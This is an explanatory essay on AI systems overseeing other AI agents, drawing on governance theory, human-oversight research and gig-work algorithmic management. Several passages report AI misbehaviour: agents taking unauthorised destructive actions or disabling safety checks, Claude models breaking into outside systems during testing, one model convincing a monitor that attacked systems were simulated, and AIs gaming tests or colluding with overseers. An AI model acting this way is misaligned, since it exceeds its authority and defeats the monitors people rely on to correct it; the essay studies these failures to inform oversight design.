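# Using AI to govern AI: what algorithmic management teaches about automated oversight of automated systems

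## What it means to use AI to govern AI

Using AI to govern AI means having one AI system help set rules for another, check whether it follows them, or restrain it when it does not. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example. A user asked an AI coding tool to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the tool issued a command to delete branches on a shared server. A second AI model reads such commands before they run, and it would block this one because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

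The coding tool in this example is an AI agent, a system that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands or using websites, with little step-by-step instruction. The agent is the overseen system, and the model that decides whether the command may run is the overseer.

### Governance as a loop

Governance means setting rules for a system, checking whether it follows them, and acting when it does not. Scholars of regulation treat these tasks as parts of a single control loop, like the target temperature, thermometer and heating switch of a thermostat. According to *Critical Issues in Science, Technology and Society Studies* (2018), a volume of conference proceedings, Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin first set out this scheme in 2001. They called the parts standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification.

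A system that lacks one of the parts does not govern anything by itself. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, discuss two United Nations tools, Haze Gazer and CycloMon, which map haze pollution and cyclones. The tools help people see a risk but do not recommend or decide anything. Similarly, a screen that shows what a company's AI agents are doing does not govern them until a person or another program compares the display with a rule and acts on the result.

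In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used this loop to classify what she called algorithmic regulation, the deliberate use of algorithmic decisions to manage risk or change behaviour. Her taxonomy has two possible settings for each part of the loop. Road traffic has easy examples of these settings.

- Standards can be fixed or adaptive. A limit of 50 km/h stays the same until an authority changes it, while software may recalculate a motorway limit every few minutes from the flow of traffic.
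- Monitoring can be reactive or pre-emptive. A speed camera detects a violation that has happened. A model that predicts which drivers will speed next month works before the event.
- Enforcement can be advice or automatic action. Software may suggest a fine to an officer, who decides, or it may send out the fine itself.

Each of the three parts has two possible settings, which makes eight forms of algorithmic regulation, so "automated oversight" can describe very different arrangements. One company might have an AI system read every record its agents produce, but let people set the rules and treat the system's findings as advice. Another might let software revise the rules, predict violations and shut agents down. Someone could object to the second arrangement and still accept the first.

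The deletion example fits some of the categories well. People wrote the rules, so the standard is largely fixed, and the block takes effect without human approval, so enforcement is automatic. The monitoring is harder to classify because the overseer judges a command the agent has already issued, which resembles reactive monitoring, but does so before any harm has occurred.

Enforcement can also take an intermediate form. Ulbricht and Yeung report a study by Bellanova and de Goede of security systems that search airline passenger records and financial data. These systems single people out for further scrutiny by human officers, which Bellanova and de Goede call "risk flagging". A flag is more than a recommendation, because the person flagged already suffers delay and anxiety, but it is not a formal penalty. An AI overseer that sends suspicious records to a human reviewer works similarly.

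Adaptive standards deserve the most caution of the six settings. In *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017), Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken point out that even the people who set up such algorithms may not understand how they learn. If an overseer revises its own standard, its owner may be unable to say afterwards which rule applied on a given day, which makes it hard to establish whether anyone broke it.

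The taxonomy also assumes, as Yeung's definition does, that somebody has specified a goal in advance. Bellanova and de Goede object that the goals of security work are often uncertain and change along the way. The same is true of much AI oversight. "Do only what the user would approve of" is a sensible goal for a coding agent, but nobody can list beforehand everything a user would approve of.

### Governing AI, governing people by algorithm, and governing AI by AI

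Discussions of this subject often run together three activities that raise different problems.

Governing AI means controlling what AI systems do, by any method. A law that requires tests before AI products go on sale governs AI, and so does an inspector who reads the test results, even if neither relies on AI.

Governing people by algorithm reverses the relationship, making software the instrument and people the subjects. It includes algorithmic management, in which software does a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, rating performance and dismissing people. Ulbricht and Yeung cite an analysis of the Uber app by Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht, who found that drivers could hardly disobey the app in practice. It measured their compliance closely, and they were under constant threat of exclusion from the platform.

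Using AI to govern AI combines the two, because software is both the instrument and the subject. Experience with managing people by algorithm is relevant, since someone must still choose what to measure and what happens after a bad result. But it only partly transfers, because a blocked AI agent does not complain, organise with others or leave for another job, as a driver can. It will usually try another way to reach the same goal.

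The overseer is itself an AI system, so somebody has to govern it as well. Lodge and Mennicken, in Andrews and colleagues, argue that an algorithm used to regulate must itself be regulated, because no algorithm is neutral. Adding an overseer therefore shifts some of the work of governing AI to governing the overseer. Whether this reduces the total work depends on whether the overseer is easier to check than the systems it watches.

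Automated compliance is the use of AI to do tasks that a regulation requires of a company, such as drafting a risk report. The AI works for the regulated company, but the regulator may also use AI to read the report. Delegation means handing a decision to a system while a person or institution remains responsible for it. A company that lets a model approve its agents' commands has delegated the approvals but is still responsible for what the agents do.

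### How to tell whether an overseer works

An overseer usually reads a transcript, the stored record of an agent's actions and, where available, its written reasoning. The overseer may see only part of the transcript. In the deletion example, it sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations.

Many overseers are classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "allowed" and "not allowed". A classifier can make two kinds of error, and the ten invented cases below include both. In these cases, a violation is an action the user did not authorise.

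| Case | What the agent wants to do | Violation? | Overseer's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the project's code | No | Allow | Correct |
| 2 | Run the project's tests | No | Allow | Correct |
| 3 | Delete branches on a shared server after a vague request | Yes | Block | Correct |
| 4 | Edit a file in the project | No | Allow | Correct |
| 5 | Install a package that the project already lists | No | Block | False alarm |
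| 6 | Read a settings file | No | Allow | Correct |
| 7 | Retry a failed release with its safety check switched off | Yes | Allow | Miss |
| 8 | Save work to the branch that the user named | No | Block | False alarm |
| 9 | Tidy the layout of the code | No | Allow | Correct |
| 10 | Delete a temporary file that the agent made | No | Allow | Correct |

The miss rate is the share of real violations that the overseer fails to flag. It misses one of the two violations, so its miss rate is 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable behaviour that it wrongly flags. It flags two of the eight acceptable cases, so its false-alarm rate is 25%. Technical papers call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Anthropic notes that the two rates trade off in practice. An overseer that blocks more readily will miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms.

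A single accuracy figure would hide all this. The overseer in the table decides seven out of ten cases correctly, while a program that allowed everything would get eight out of ten right but miss every violation.

The share of blocks that are justified also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of examined cases that are violations. In the table the base rate is 20%, and one block in three is justified. Suppose instead that only 10 actions in 1,000 were violations. With the same two error rates, the overseer would catch 5 of them and raise about 248 false alarms, so only one block in fifty would be justified. The people who deal with its decisions would find the overseer much less useful, even though it is no worse than before.

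### From AI guardians to daily practice

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni set out an early version of the idea in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016). They called for research on "AI Guardians", second-order systems that would check whether working AI systems had strayed from their programmers' guidelines and bring back any that had. *Keeping AI Legal*, also by Etzioni and Etzioni, calls such systems oversight programs and presents them as aids to human auditors, inspectors and police.

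The Etzionis described several kinds of guardian. An interrogator would investigate failures, for example if a company had bought several hundred drones and wanted to know why that make kept crashing. An auditor would review decisions, such as the treatment recommendations that software makes in intensive care units. A monitor would travel with a self-driving car to make sure it did not learn to speed by copying human drivers. An enforcer would help to apply rules. It might warn a military contractor whose computers had been hacked repeatedly, then alert the contractor's clients or suspend its clearance if the warnings failed. An ethics bot would infer a person's moral preferences from their past behaviour and pass them on to the person's machines. It might tell a financial program to invest only in socially responsible companies.

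These kinds cover the whole governance loop. The interrogator, auditor and monitor gather information, the enforcer changes behaviour, and the ethics bot supplies a standard. The enforcer example fits less well, because it warns and penalises a company with weak security, which makes it a case of governing an organisation by algorithm.

The Etzionis thought a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system could not outwit it. They compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison works for narrow checks with a clear threshold. It is less convincing for a question such as whether a user really consented to a deletion, which requires some understanding of what the user meant. An AI system, unlike wiring, may also look for ways around its guardian. On the question of who guards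 the guardians, the Etzionis answered that humans should have the ultimate say and that every such system should have an off switch.

Rahwan (2017) discussed the proposal in *Society-in-the-Loop*, under the heading "Algorithms Watching Algorithms". He started from the "human in the loop", an operator who corrects an automated system and can be held accountable for it. Rahwan thought this was enough when everyone agrees on the goal, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot. For a system that filters the news for millions of people, he thought society also has to decide which values the system should serve, and who gains and who loses. He called this "society in the loop".

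In his account, an oversight algorithm would check compliance with what society had agreed. One of his examples is a program that measures the bias of a news filter in real time and raises an alarm when the bias passes a threshold. People still have to decide what counts as bias and how much is too much.

Rahwan also argued for watching systems continuously because an AI system might recognise a simulated test and behave differently in it. He compared this to a "defeat device", software or hardware that lets a car pass its official emissions test and then pollute on the road. Both are examples of gaming, which means satisfying the measure used to enforce a rule while defeating the rule's purpose. Checks under real conditions are harder to game than a single test before approval, and automation could make them affordable.

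A year later the idea reached a wider audience through the World Economic Forum's website. In *To govern AI, we might need to use AI*, Entsminger, Esposito and Tse argued that demands for transparency assume that people know what to look for, when they may not even notice that an AI system is influencing them. They did not propose a design for an overseer in this short opinion piece, but they asked how anyone would know that collusion was not emerging "between the watchers and the watched". Collusion here means that an overseer and an overseen system, or several overseen systems, cooperate against the interest of those they serve. An overseer can also fail without any cooperation, through correlated errors, which are mistakes that two systems tend to make on the same cases, so that the second does not catch what the first missed.

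By 2026 AI oversight of AI had become an ordinary product feature, at least in software development. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a classifier that reviews an agent's actions before they run. In August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

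## The case for AI overseers and the limits of human ones

When a classifier approves a coding tool's commands, a model makes decisions the user would otherwise make. The argument for this arrangement has four premises.

1. AI systems act in volumes and at speeds that people cannot review.
2. People placed in the loop often fail to oversee even when they have the time.
3. AI can do parts of the work well enough.
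4. Checking can cost less than doing.

The conclusion is that AI should take over part of the oversight. Someone could agree that people are weak overseers and still doubt that AI is better, so each premise needs its own evidence.

### Premise 1: more activity than people can review

In 2026, after finding several cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during testing and training, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours, or roughly 85 working years. One minute is also very little time for such records, since the runs in which Claude had broken into outside systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours each.

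Speed is a separate problem. In Communications of the ACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, the engineer Rahul Chandel describes a messaging platform that sent two million notices a second across 47 markets, while every new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance review. He concludes that governance must move at machine speed. But the delay came from approving new algorithms, not from checking messages. Legal review may take weeks because the questions are hard, and a faster reviewer would help only if it answered them correctly.

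Public authorities are further behind. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the intermittent monitoring available to regulators does not equip them to oversee AI agents or step in when necessary.

Sending more actions to human reviewers may make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second may be less safe, though most people would call it safer, because every referral uses up attention and a tired reviewer starts to approve without reading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation. It can set in unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails.

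Premise 1 is clearly true of the largest developers. But it supports automation in general more than AI in particular, since ordinary software can search text for IP addresses. The volume is also partly a choice, because an operator could run fewer agents or hold risky actions until a person has time to review them. Reviewing a random sample would show how common violations are, but it would not stop every one.

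### Premise 2: people in the loop miss things

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. A typical algorithm gives a judge a score for how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Green sorted the policies into three approaches and compared each with research on how people behave.

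- Twenty policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. By the letter of these rules, a nominal human approval is enough to escape the restriction.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion, meaning that an official may override the algorithm. People tend to override at the wrong moments. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, while judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, so more people stayed in detention.
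- Seven require "meaningful" human input, from someone who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and weighs other information. Yet explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

Green's first criticism is therefore that the policies require something people cannot reliably do. The second is that they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame when the algorithms fail. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the human investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

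Green also reports a counterexample, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of this evidence concerns predictions about people, which an official cannot check on the spot. Code should be easier for humans to oversee, because anyone can run it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested that case by giving 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants decided for themselves when they were satisfied with the code. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, a miss rate of about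 61% if every unfixed defect counts as a miss. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. A recent failure may also have helped briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These are small numbers from a laboratory, and nothing depended on the code. Even so, participants had the time, the code and a warning, and they did not fix most of the silent defects.

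Professionals take similar short cuts deliberately. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at least weekly, 12 of them at the authors' own company, Microsoft. Besides reviewing finished work, these developers set limits before starting an agent, planned with it and watched it run. But they found agent-written code difficult to review, and a common short cut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the silent defects passed the checks, so anyone who relied on passing tests would have missed all of them.

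People may get better at this with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic usage data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, which could be a sensible use of limited attention. However, Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and success in fixing the silent defects.

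### Skill loss among overseers

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared for the rare cases when they must take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

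Within a working session, repeated requests for permission cause approval fatigue, and users stop paying attention to what they approve. Over a longer period, people who no longer do the work lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely.

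The evidence for lasting skill loss is weaker than the evidence for inattention. The best-known field study looked at colonoscopy, in which doctors check for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found an adenoma in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why this result is contested: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and detection of advanced lesions did not fall significantly.

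Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of cause, but they cover minutes instead of months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The rules for excluding participants may have exaggerated the gap, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test beforehand and found a smaller one, 71% against 77%. People who had asked the assistant for answers did worst, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the group without AI. This suggests that the kind of help a reviewer gets may matter, although the experiments tested fractions and not oversight.

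AI overseers could add to the problem. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models organisations that choose how much to spend on keeping staff able to find errors without an automated checker. In the simulated results below, each organisation has had a working checker for a long time and then loses it.

| Automated checker | Routine practice kept | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
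|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Organisations in the model cut back on practice because it stops being worthwhile, not because they are careless. While a good checker works, extra human skill prevents few additional errors. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the worst (8.8% against 15.0%), but it misses more during interruptions (41.3% against 23.0%).

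These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is a serious problem for any plan for people to take over when the AI overseer fails. Better AI overseers would make premise 2 hold more strongly. Some industries already require practice for this reason. Gan and Gan report that a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming.

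### Whether better design can rescue human oversight

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. If so, poor human oversight may result more from how the work is arranged than from a fixed human limit.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make the fullest case for this view. They treat oversight as a job that an organisation must assign, train and equip, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They list conditions for doing it well, which amount to five questions:

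- Does the overseer have the right information?
- Can the overseer notice the signals that matter?
- Does the overseer interpret them correctly?
- Does the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness to act?
- Is there an intervention that would work in time?

The questions help locate a failure. In the Python experiment, the information was on the screen and participants were free to change the code, so their difficulty was in noticing and interpreting the defect. A police officer who doubts a match but has no authority to drop it has a different problem, which better software would not solve.

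Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. A radiologist corrects one wrong report, a developer watches for declining accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer can order retraining. They turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. This was a planning exercise and did not measure whether oversight caught more errors. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact.

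Mitchell and colleagues propose more specific measures. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, regularly do some of the work without AI, and rotate between tasks. An organisation could plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. It could also track how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that employers might use the data to judge performance.

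Some of these measures have support. Green notes that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve results, and regards the upper limit of human oversight as an open question. But careful review takes more time per case, so it suits a small number of important decisions better than millions of routine ones. Better design therefore partly answers premise 2 but does not address premise 1.

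### Premise 3: whether AI does the work well enough

In *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives three reasons to expect AI to help at least somewhat with governing AI. The first is that AI already does some of this work. Companies use it to watch for misuse and to give feedback during training, and language models have found vulnerabilities in real code.

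These uses show that AI can contribute to oversight. To show that it does so well enough, people and AI overseers would have to judge the same cases, including the same dangerous commands, so that their miss rates and false-alarm rates can be compared. What counts as well enough also depends on how much harm a miss would do.

Anthropic's investigation shows that AI auditors can miss serious incidents. Before searching 481 million transcripts, the company ran a smaller AI-led search, which overlooked a set of transcripts containing another break-in. It later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the most worrying one, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the systems under attack were simulated. The accuracy of AI auditors therefore has to be measured for each kind of task,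 and premise 3 depends on the results.

### Premise 4: whether checking is cheap

Brundage's second reason is that "old AIs can gang up on new AIs". Training an AI system costs more than running it, which Brundage calls the training/inference gap (inference means running a trained model). By the time developers finish a new model, they can run a great many copies of their older ones to question it and search its behaviour for signs of danger.

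The developer can also use more computing power on each check, by letting an older model reason for longer or by sampling its answers thousands or millions of times. Or it can train a model for one job, such as detecting deception, and that model might do the job better than a more capable general model.

The advantage depends on a sizeable share of the world's computing power going to this work, as Brundage acknowledges, and how to ensure that is still an open question. Chips that run checks cannot serve customers at the same time, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to check less.

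The gap also matters less after release. The new model can then run in many copies too, so the relevant comparison is between the cost of an action and the cost of checking it. An overseer as large as the agent may save little if it reads everything the agent does. Checking selectively costs less, but it can miss things. In Anthropic's two-stage search, Claude read only the roughly 2% of transcripts that the first scan passed on, so it could not catch anything that scan had dropped. Running a thousand copies of one model also doesn't provide a thousand independent opinions, since the copies tend to miss the same cases.

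Some work is also harder to check than to do. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. Checking takes little effort when the result can be tested directly, as when a program either runs or crashes, but much more when the checker has to repeat the work.

### From weak human overseers to AI overseers

Weak human oversight is a reason to look for an alternative, but it isn't evidence that the alternative works. If people miss 61% of silent defects, as in the Python experiment, an AI overseer might miss 20% of them or 80%, and we can't infer which from the human rate.

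An AI system that performs well on its own may not help a human overseer. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In a radiology study it also cites, radiologists combined the AI's predictions badly with their own information and gave them too little weight, whereas the London police trusted their system too much. A company that adds an AI adviser to a human reviewer cannot assume that the pair will perform as well as the better of the two would alone.

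Brundage's third reason is that AI can improve human decisions. Brundage suggests AI advisers, mediators that propose compromises in negotiations, and simulators that let officials think through unfamiliar situations, and describes all of them as speculative. These tools leave the decision with a person, whereas an overseer that blocks a command makes the decision itself, at least until someone reverses it.

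Some arrangements combine AI and human oversight. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, who can investigate without having to act faster than the agent.

The argument also does not specify which part of the oversight should pass to AI. A reader of Chandel's article objected that governance requires a separation of powers, and compared a self-governing system to a corporation that writes and enforces its own laws. Chandel replied that people would write the rules, that the proposal was mainly about routine compliance such as fraud detection, and that complex cases would go to a human expert. This claim is narrower than the article's title suggests, and easier to defend. But the proposal still requires software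 that can recognise a complex case, so it still depends on premise 3.

Finally, the argument rests on the assumption that the overseen system will run, which Green does not share. He rejects both unsupervised algorithms and a general ban. Instead, he proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A company could apply the same test to an AI agent and withhold a task from it until there is evidence that the overseer, human or AI, catches enough violations.

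## What the algorithmic management of workers shows

Ride-hailing and delivery companies have used software to oversee workers for more than a decade, and their experience provides some of the best evidence on what automated oversight does once it becomes routine. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) named the practice algorithmic management in a study of how Uber and Lyft drivers responded to software that assigned their jobs and evaluated their performance. The term covers both the software and the company policies that determine the consequences of its outputs, such as closing the accounts of low-rated drivers.

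Companies use algorithms to manage workers mainly because of scale, which is also the main reason to use AI to oversee AI. As of April 2016, more than 450,000 drivers used Uber's app each month, according to company figures cited in Rosenblat and Hwang (2016). With one supervisor for every 50 drivers, Uber would have needed more than 9,000 supervisors.

### How a platform manages a worker

Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, describe algorithmic management in India. They interviewed 16 gig workers, who drive, deliver or do home repairs through an app and are paid per job. They also spoke to 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates.

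A new delivery rider uploads documents, watches training videos and can start earning within hours. From then on the platform collects data, including the rider's location, log-in and log-out times, the share of orders accepted, customers' ratings and complaints, and how efficiently the rider travels. The rider must also take a selfie periodically, which computer vision software uses to check that the rider has not lent the account to somebody else and is wearing the company uniform. Some platforms collect more than the job seems to require, such as workers' location while the app is off or which competing apps they use.

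To assign orders, the software predicts demand from past and current conditions and tries to keep the right number of workers available. It might offer an order only to riders within 5 km. When demand peaks, such as during a festival, the platform offers extra pay to workers who log in. People write the business rules, but no person chooses who gets a particular order.

The scores are mostly simple arithmetic. Ride-hailing apps average the stars that passengers give. *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (Hasan and Hasan, 2026) sets out the more detailed definitions that freelance marketplaces publish. On Fiverr, where clients hire designers, programmers and writers, a freelancer's response rate is the share of their first replies over the previous 90 days that they sent within 24 hours. Its competitor Upwork calculates a Job Success Score from contract outcomes and client feedback. Upwork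 warns freelancers who score below 79% that they may struggle to reach new clients.

A low score can also end a worker's access to work. The Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the low ratings persisted. The European Data Protection Board summarises these findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Suspended drivers earned nothing through Uber until they regained access.

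In a 2020 review of research on algorithms at work, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin grouped what these algorithms do into six functions that serve three purposes.

| Purpose | Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Restricting | Limits what workers can see or choose | Offers a rider only nearby orders |
| Direct | Recommending | Suggests what to do | Proposes a route |
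| Evaluate | Recording | Collects data on behaviour | Tracks location and log-in times |
| Evaluate | Rating | Turns the data into a score | Averages passengers' stars |
| Discipline | Replacing | Removes workers and passes their jobs to others | Closes an account after a set number of infractions |
| Discipline | Rewarding | Gives good performers more work or pay | Pays a bonus for reaching a target number of orders |

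Directing, evaluating and disciplining roughly match standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification, the three parts of the governance loop. Several of the functions already have counterparts in the oversight of AI agents. For example, a setting can restrict a coding agent to one folder, and a transcript records what it does.

### How far the practice has spread

Algorithmic management is now common well beyond ride-hailing. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on a survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. More than 6,000 mid-level managers took part, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement from TUAC, the trade union committee that advises the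 OECD. New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work* gives the adoption rates as 90% of US companies and 79% of European ones.

These rates look less dramatic given how broadly the survey defined algorithmic management. An OECD report lists the 15 uses the survey covered, which range from allocating work schedules to tracking location, analysing the tone of phone calls and sanctioning poor performance. A shop that uses software to draw up the weekly rota counts as using algorithmic management, even if a person makes every other decision. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* notes that tools that evaluate workers were very common only in the United States.

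The survey also asked managers, not the people they manage. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions and job satisfaction. But even though the tools are supposed to help them, they complained that it was unclear who was accountable for the software's recommendations, that they could not easily follow its logic, and that workers' health was inadequately protected.

### What workers cannot see

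Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied Uber drivers in 2016 and found an information asymmetry, meaning that Uber knew much more than the drivers did. The company has data on every trip in a city, while each driver knows only their own trips. According to Hasan and Hasan's summary of the study, Uber used passengers' ratings to control drivers who could not see how the company judged them.

People find it hard to follow a standard they cannot read. Hasan and Hasan also describe Hatim Rahman's 2021 study of a large freelance platform, which found that the evaluation algorithm was opaque and kept changing. Freelancers could not tell which behaviour counted, so they experimented with the system or restricted what they did. Rahman called this an "invisible cage".

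When Kumar and Narayanan asked the Indian workers who distributed orders and set pay, they often named a supervisor, a store manager or "a team in Bangalore", although software makes most of these decisions. Some people in the study also suspected that platforms slow down a worker's orders just before the worker earns a bonus. Interviews cannot establish whether this happens, and a slowdown near the target could also be due to chance or a quiet hour at the end of a shift. The workers have no way to find out whether the system is fair or rigged.

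### What ratings measure

Platforms leave much of the evaluation of workers to customers, who do it for free. Rosenblat and colleagues (2017), cited by Hasan and Hasan, argued that this turns consumers into managers whose biases enter employment decisions without accountability. An employer who dismissed drivers because of their ethnicity would break the law in many countries. But if prejudiced passengers give those drivers lower ratings, and software suspends everyone below a threshold, the drivers lose their work without any manager having discriminated. Estimating how much bias enters this way would require data on ratings and workers' backgrounds.

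Ratings also drift upward over time. A 2022 study by Filippas and colleagues, cited by Hasan and Hasan, found that most scores end up near the top of the scale, so any lower score stands out. Suppose a platform suspends drivers whose average falls below 4.6 out of 5. A driver with 18 five-star ratings and 2 one-star ratings averages exactly 4.6. Another one-star rating lowers the average to 4.43, and the platform suspends the driver even though 18 of 21 passengers gave five stars. It would also suspend a driver who received four stars, meaning "good", from every passenger.

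A rating can be wrong even when the customer is honest. Hasan and Hasan interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh, where power cuts and internet failures are common. The freelancers described 65 cases in which an outage, a broken device, an illness or another absence interrupted their work. In 44 cases there was no lasting loss, often because the freelancer could explain the problem and agree on a new deadline. In the other 21, the freelancer lost clients, ratings, visibility or an account, and 17 of these losses came through a client. Typically, the client didn't know about the outage, assumed the silent freelancer was unreliable and hired someone else. Sometimes the client also left a bad rating, and the platform stored it without recording the outage that caused it.

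In July 2024 the Bangladeshi government shut down the internet across the country. Meem Jahan, a web designer with six or seven projects under way, lost five clients. The two who stayed had seen the news on the BBC. The outage and her conduct were the same for all of them, so whether a client stayed depended on what that client happened to know.

Hasan and Hasan conclude that a platform can penalise people unfairly without misjudging them itself, by recording a client's mistaken judgement without its context. Their counts come from one small sample, and they reused interviews from a broader study whose questions did not specifically cover how outages affected ratings. They may also understate the platforms' role, because freelancers who fell in the rankings rarely knew why.

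Software can miss context even when no customer is involved. Deliveroo's system in Italy reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been sick or on strike. A Bologna court ruled this unlawful in 2020 (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Some useful work leaves no data at all. Konjen (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* that automated evaluation leaves out mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions because they are hard to measure. That paper is conceptual and presents no data, but the Bologna and Bangladesh cases fit its claim that algorithms often lack the context to interpret the data they have.

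### Deactivation and its errors

In India, according to Kumar and Narayanan, automated systems can end a worker's access after a set number of infractions, with no clear process for appeal. One interviewee said platforms sometimes deactivate accounts permanently without explanation, in some cases after workers had raised concerns or joined protests. A driver said his platform deactivates drivers when a customer complains about an accident, even if someone else caused it. Workers who wanted to contest a penalty often reached only a chatbot or a support chat, which worked well for urgent problems such as a cancelled order but badly for disputes about pay or deactivation.

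A few dozen interviews cannot show how often this happens. The Uber case is firmer evidence that it happens at a large company, because a regulator investigated. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for making decisions about drivers entirely by software and telling them too little about it. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the regulator's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has stopped the practices but appealed the fine.

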